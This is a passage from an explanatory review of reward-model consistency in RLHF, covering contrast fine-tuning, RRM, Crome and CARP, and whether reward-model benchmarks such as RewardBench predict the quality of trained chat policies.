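Contrast fine-tuning addresses the inconsistency more directly than ConvexDA and RewardFusion. Shen and colleagues built the additional mismatched pairs from each dataset's training split. Fine-tuning raised response consistency by 10.6 points and instruction consistency by 13.5, nearly three times the gains from ConvexDA and RewardFusion combined.

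The reason it works better is visible in the ranking loss. Suppose the data contain both halves of an item, so that $r^A$ should beat $r^B$ under $I^A$ and lose to it under $I^B$. A reward model that looks only at the response gives the same lead $d$ to $r^A$ both times, and its loss over the two comparisons is

$$-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d).$$

This is smallest when $d = 0$, so a model that ignores the instruction does best by giving both responses the same score, and it can only improve on that by using the instruction.

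Shen and colleagues call the improvement unfair because the reward model was trained on the format of the test. That is a good reason not to rank contrast fine-tuning against ConvexDA as a general method, but a weaker reason to discount the result. The training and test examples came from separate splits, so the model could not simply memorise the answers, and ordinary test accuracy rose by a point, more than with ConvexDA or RewardFusion. The reward model was not tested on another kind of mismatch, such as prompts that differ by one edited word. Even after training on the test format, it stayed about 19 points below human judges on both measures. Shen and colleagues used this reward model, rather than one with ConvexDA or RewardFusion, to train their improved chat model.

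### Later methods that target the prompt

Researchers have since developed training methods that make the reward depend more on the prompt without using the Contrast Instructions format. They test these methods mainly on RewardBench, a public benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses to a prompt higher. Its four categories are Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Chat-Hard comes closest to measuring response consistency because part of it comes from LLMBar, a dataset in which some of the worse responses answer a similar but different instruction.

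In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) shuffled a preference dataset twice, which gave each prompt its own two responses and four borrowed from other prompts. They labeled each of the prompt's own responses better than every borrowed one, which yields eight new comparisons, and labeled any two borrowed responses a tie, which yields six more. Even the response that people rejected is labeled better than the borrowed ones, on the assumption that it at least attempts the question. Most of these comparisons are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an existing reward model on a random half and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing responses with random ones from other prompts is effective.

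Liu and colleagues say their method, RRM, differs from Contrast Instructions in that it considers all combinations of prompts and responses across examples. The drawback is that a response taken at random from another example rarely comes close to answering the prompt. For that to happen, the shuffle would have to pair, for example, a question about RAM with a response to a question about ROM.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) proposed Crome, which makes finer comparisons. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs the same answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. A reward model that ignored the question could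 not fit both kinds of example, because it would have to score one answer higher under the original question and score them equally under the new one. In an ablation, adding the ties gave better RewardBench results than training on the rewritten answers alone.

CARP, from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measures how much of the prompt one can recover from the response. Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each and trained a decoder, a simple linear map, to predict the embedding of the prompt from features of the response. Several responses to one prompt share its subject but differ in style, so the decoder learns to rely on the subject. Its squared error, $s$, is low when the response reflects the prompt well. The reward model then trains on a modified ranking loss:

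$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(I \circ r^+) - R_\theta(I \circ r^-) + k\,(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

The constant $k$ sets the strength of the signal. If the preferred response reflects the prompt better, the added term is negative, and the preferred response needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. For example, with an added term of −1, a lead of two points gives a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.13. If the preferred response reflects the prompt less well, training pushes the two scores apart less strongly than usual.

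CARP raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83% on Gemma-2-9B, the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's open language model Gemma 2. Those figures count all comparisons equally. The table instead averages the scores for the four categories, which allows a rough comparison between studies. All the models in the table started from Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues' models compare two responses and pick one, while the others give each response a single score.

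| Study | Reward model | Average | Chat-Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Standard | 80.6 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| | RRM | 84.2 | 65.6 | 83.9 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Standard | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| | RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| | Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Standard | 83.1 | 63.4 | 89.7 |
| | RRM | 84.4 | 68.0 | 81.0 |
| | CARP | 85.4 | 68.9 | 88.2 |

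The training data differed between studies, so the gains within each study are more informative than the total scores. On Chat-Hard, RRM beat Crome and came within a point of CARP. Much of the newer methods' overall lead over RRM comes from their Safety scores.

CARP also has trouble with safety. A good refusal of a harmful request may contain little about the request, so the decoder's error is high and the refusal looks off-topic, while the harmful answer looks relevant. Lu and colleagues switch the extra term off when the preferred response has a much higher error than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of training pairs. Safety accuracy still fell by 1.5 points on the larger model and by 4.2 points on a two-billion-parameter one. It fell far more on both models with their version of RRM, perhaps because RRM labels a refusal borrowed from another prompt as rejected, even though it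 can be a good response to a harmful request.

Lu and colleagues also tested relevance more directly. They wrote two longer versions of good responses, one that stayed faithful to the question and one that drifted slightly off topic. The standard reward model preferred the faithful version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while CARP's preferred it 64.2% of the time. Both figures are rough because the responses came from only 100 preference pairs, but the first is a sign that a model trained on the ranking loss alone can still miss small mismatches.

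CARP's signal is probably weakest on prompts as similar as those about RAM and ROM. Their embeddings should be close, so the decoder's error would be about the same whichever prompt the response answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the signal may favour responses that are on topic but wrong. "Read-Only Memory" would be one such response to the question about RAM.

RRM, Crome and CARP also don't constrain prompt offsets, because all three compare responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a loss that also trains the offset, by adding a term that pulls a prompt's average score towards the average human rating of its responses. They trained otherwise identical models with the correct averages, with averages shuffled between prompts, and without the term, then used each model to select the best 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion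 parameters, people had rated the responses selected by the model trained on correct averages 0.11 to 0.12 points more helpful, on a scale of 0 to 4, than those selected by either of the other models. That model was slightly less accurate on pairs of responses to the same prompt than the model trained without the term (75.3% against 76.1%), so the model with less useful offsets would have scored higher on an ordinary accuracy test.

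## Does a more consistent reward model produce a better chat model?

A more consistent reward model may produce a better chat model, but the direct evidence is a single comparison. Shen and colleagues trained one policy against a standard reward model and another against a reward model with contrast fine-tuning, and raters preferred the second policy's answers. Neither run used ConvexDA or RewardFusion, so the experiment doesn't show whether those fixes improve a chat model.

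### The experiment and its results

Both runs followed StackLLaMA, a public recipe for applying RLHF to LLaMA-7B with questions and answers from StackExchange. The recipe splits the data into three parts, one each for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The two policies started from the same supervised model, and only the reward model was meant to differ.

On StackExchange, contrast fine-tuning raised response consistency from 50.1 to 60.9 and instruction consistency from 48.2 to 58.4. The more consistent reward model still failed about four items in ten. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was 67.9, compared with 67.3 for the standard reward model.

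For each of 500 test questions, raters said which of the two policies' answers they preferred. They also judged each answer on its own, accepting it only if it addressed the question adequately, had no significant error and contained nothing redundant. Three more raters with expertise in computer science then repeated both tasks. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Judgment | Standard, first raters | Contrast, first raters | Standard, second raters | Contrast, second raters |
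|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 31.1 | 42.2 | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| Accepted | 44.0 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Rejected | 26.0 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

The remaining judgments were "unsure", including 26.7% of the first group's preferences and 25.0% of the second group's. Both groups of raters preferred the contrast policy by about 11 points, but its acceptance rate was 8 points higher with the first group and only 4 points higher with the second. Raters were unsure about its answers less often, but they also rejected them slightly more often.

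The number of judgments behind these percentages is unclear. They don't fit one verdict for each of 500 questions, because 31.1% of 500 is 155.5. They may combine several raters' votes, but much smaller samples also fit. Counts of 19, 14 and 12 out of 45 would give the first raters' preferences, and 19, 14 and 11 out of 44 would give the second raters'. With 500 independent verdicts, the margin of error on the 11-point lead would be about 7 points. With 45, the lead would be five votes, which could easily be chance.

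Raters also scored each answer's relevance, usefulness and factuality as 0%, 50% or 100%. Shen and colleagues ran MT-Bench, a set of reasoning and instruction-following questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Standard RM | Contrast fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
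| MT-Bench, multi-turn | 2.39 | 3.18 |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant (p < 0.01), and the two groups of raters agreed closely on all three qualities. The MT-Bench gains suggest the improvement carried over to questions outside StackExchange, although Shen and colleagues give no error bars for them. Both policies were weak chat models, with scores below 4 out of 10.

### Why did usefulness improve but not relevance?

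Relevance had little room to improve because the standard policy's answers already scored 92.4%. The supervised model had learned to write about the question it was given, so during PPO the reward model would rarely have scored an answer to a different question. Contrast fine-tuning trains a reward model to check whether a response matches its instruction, so it might otherwise be expected to improve relevance most.

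The relevance rating also covered only the topic of an answer, so it would not penalise "Read-Only Memory" as an answer to the RAM question. Closer attention to the exact question could therefore raise usefulness without changing relevance. But fewer such mistakes should also make answers more accurate, and factuality rose by less than a point.

The published answers suggest another explanation. One user asked whether "lemonade" is countable and whether you can ask for "a lemonade". The contrast policy answered that the word is usually uncountable but can also mean a glass of lemonade. The standard policy first said that the word cannot refer to a single glass, then recommended ordering "a lemonade" in a restaurant. Both answers are relevant, but only the first is clear.

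Shen and colleagues noticed that the standard policy's answers tended to become less useful as they went on. The standard policy's answer is longer in all seven published pairs. Several of its answers continue into invented comments from other users, one of whom thanks the answer's author. The contrast policy sometimes does this too, but more briefly.

A policy that ended its answers sooner would probably score higher on usefulness and acceptance, even if its answers fit the question no better. Seven pairs are too few to establish this, and Shen and colleagues don't report average answer lengths. Shorter answers weren't always better. When a user asked how to start learning Salesforce, the contrast policy offered little more than a link, while the standard policy suggested an order of study.

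### Did inconsistency cause the difference?

Shen and colleagues conclude that a more inconsistent reward model makes inaccurate or less useful answers more likely. The usefulness result fits this conclusion, but the factuality result barely supports the claim about accuracy. The comparison also covers only two reward models, and showing that harm grows with inconsistency would take several, with different levels of consistency but otherwise similar training.

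The contrast model was also trained on more examples than the standard one, and extra preference data of any kind might have improved the policy. A fairer control would have been trained on the same number of additional ordinary pairs. If Shen and colleagues trained the standard policy against the public StackLLaMA checkpoint, which they used for the standard RM's consistency scores, the two reward models may also have differed in other training details.

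The two reward models may also differ in the spread of their scores. If contrast fine-tuning widened the score gap between good and bad responses, PPO would have had a stronger signal even where both models ranked the responses identically. Both runs adjusted the KL penalty automatically during training, which may have reduced this effect. Shen and colleagues do not report the spread of the scores or how far each policy moved from its starting point.

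They also report only one training run per reward model. Reinforcement learning can give different results with another random seed, and the p-value accounts for the choice of questions but not for this variation between runs. The second group of raters helps confirm the judgments but cannot replace repeated training.

### Which scoring errors can reach the policy?

The mathematics of RLHF gives a separate reason to expect some harm from inconsistency, and it shows which kind of error matters. With the reward and KL terms of the PPO objective alone, the best possible policy is

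$$\pi^*(r \mid I) = \frac{1}{Z(I)}\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(r \mid I)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_\theta(I \circ r)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the supervised model by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(I)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a prompt offset $c(I)$ to every score multiplies each product and $Z(I)$ by the same factor, $\exp(c(I)/\beta)$. The offset therefore cancels and the best policy stays the same, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues show in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

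Errors in the ranking of responses to one prompt do not cancel. For two responses to the same instruction,

$$\frac{\pi^*(r_1 \mid I)}{\pi^*(r_2 \mid I)} = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(r_1 \mid I)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(r_2 \mid I)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_\theta(I \circ r_1) - R_\theta(I \circ r_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the supervised model answers the RAM question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise writes "Read-Only Memory". With $\beta$ at 0.2, the best policy depends on the score gap as follows.

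| Score of the right answer minus score of the wrong one | Chance that the best policy answers correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0 | 90% |
| −0.2 | 77% |
| −1 | 6% |

In this ideal setting, low instruction consistency is therefore harmless to the extent that it comes from prompt offsets. Low response consistency is more worrying because it means that the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt wrongly, but the damage still depends on how likely the policy is to write the wrong response. If the supervised model almost never answered "Read-Only Memory", a small scoring error would hardly matter. This may be why the standard policy stayed on topic even though its reward model did no better than chance on response consistency.

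In practice, PPO stops before it reaches the best policy and learns from a limited sample of responses. An offset doesn't favour any response on average, but it adds noise in a small sample, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that this noise can make learning unstable. PPO reduces the noise by subtracting a value function's prediction of the reward, but the value function can be hard to train.

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding an offset to the reward changes PPO's update. It does not change the update in direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Other algorithms, such as GRPO, sample several responses to each prompt and subtract their average score. This removes a shared offset exactly, as *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) shows in a study of coding agents.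 Offsets still matter if engineers use the scores to filter a dataset across prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found.

### Do reward model tests predict policy quality?

Contrast Instructions is useful for choosing a reward model only if its scores help predict how good the trained policy will be. Researchers haven't tested this with a range of reward models. They have tested whether ordinary accuracy predicts policy quality, and the early results were discouraging. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. Their reward models were based on Longformer, an older language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

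*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) offers a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but a policy also learns from the size of the gaps between their scores. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the responses the policy is likely to write to one prompt. A reward model that gave every good response 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 would be perfectly accurate, but the policy would learn from it very slowly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

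Experiments tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong reward model in place of human judgment. One of the reward models compared had perfect accuracy but deliberately compressed scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on responses from an existing dataset.

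The negative figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but uninformative, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer training, inaccurate reward models can also start to make the policy worse.

Contrast Instructions is limited as a predictor of chat model quality because it measures only rankings and uses responses that people preferred for other prompts, which a policy may rarely write. The best reward model also depended on the policy in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so no single score could rank reward models for every use.

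*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the value of a benchmark depends on how engineers use the reward model. On most of its tasks, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection, which doesn't change the policy.

Benchmark scores were less closely related to policy quality under PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those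 used in PPO, even if its benchmark score was high.

The Focus part of RewardBench 2 closely resembles response consistency. A language model slightly rewrites a user's prompt, and responses to the rewritten versions serve as the three wrong answers. A reward model that ignored the prompt should score about 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.4%, and several others scored above 95%. The best recent reward models can therefore detect many such mismatches, though the rewrites may be easier to tell apart than RAM and ROM.

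Focus scores correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores on most other parts of the benchmark did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the tasks they used to judge the results, which included maths, coding and factual questions but did not directly test the skill that Focus measures. The weaker correlation therefore doesn't show that prompt matching is unimportant, but an engineer who cares about it also has to test the policy on similar prompts.

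### Where reward models still matter

Developers now often train models on maths and coding by checking the final answer automatically, so they don't need a learned reward model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 prompts at a time. Training with an automatic checker on maths prompts raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of maths problems, from 71.6 to 79.8, while training with a reward model on chat prompts raised it to 79.2.

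The results for open-ended conversation were very different. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model, the policy trained with the checker won 29.9% of the time and the one trained with the reward model won 61.2%. Both the reward and the prompts contributed to this gap, since replacing the checker with the reward model on the same maths prompts added only 4.4 points.

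Yin and colleagues also trained policies with two smaller reward models from the same Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The table shows their results next to the scores that Malik and colleagues report for the same reward models. Arena-Hard is another test of open-ended answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Focus | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 96.0 | 54.0 | 80.3 |
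| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 96.6 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The largest reward model led by about nine points on RewardBench 2. The policy trained with it did better on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly worse on Arena-Hard, so even a large lead did not produce a policy that was better on both. The Qwen reward model also had no clear advantage in training a Qwen policy, which suggests that the mismatch problem Malik and colleagues found does not arise in every setup.

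These runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to its starting point. Without that penalty, the optimal policy always writes the response that the reward model scores highest, even if the reward model has ranked the wrong response first. Open-ended requests are the most exposed to such errors because they have no reference answer for an automatic checker to use.
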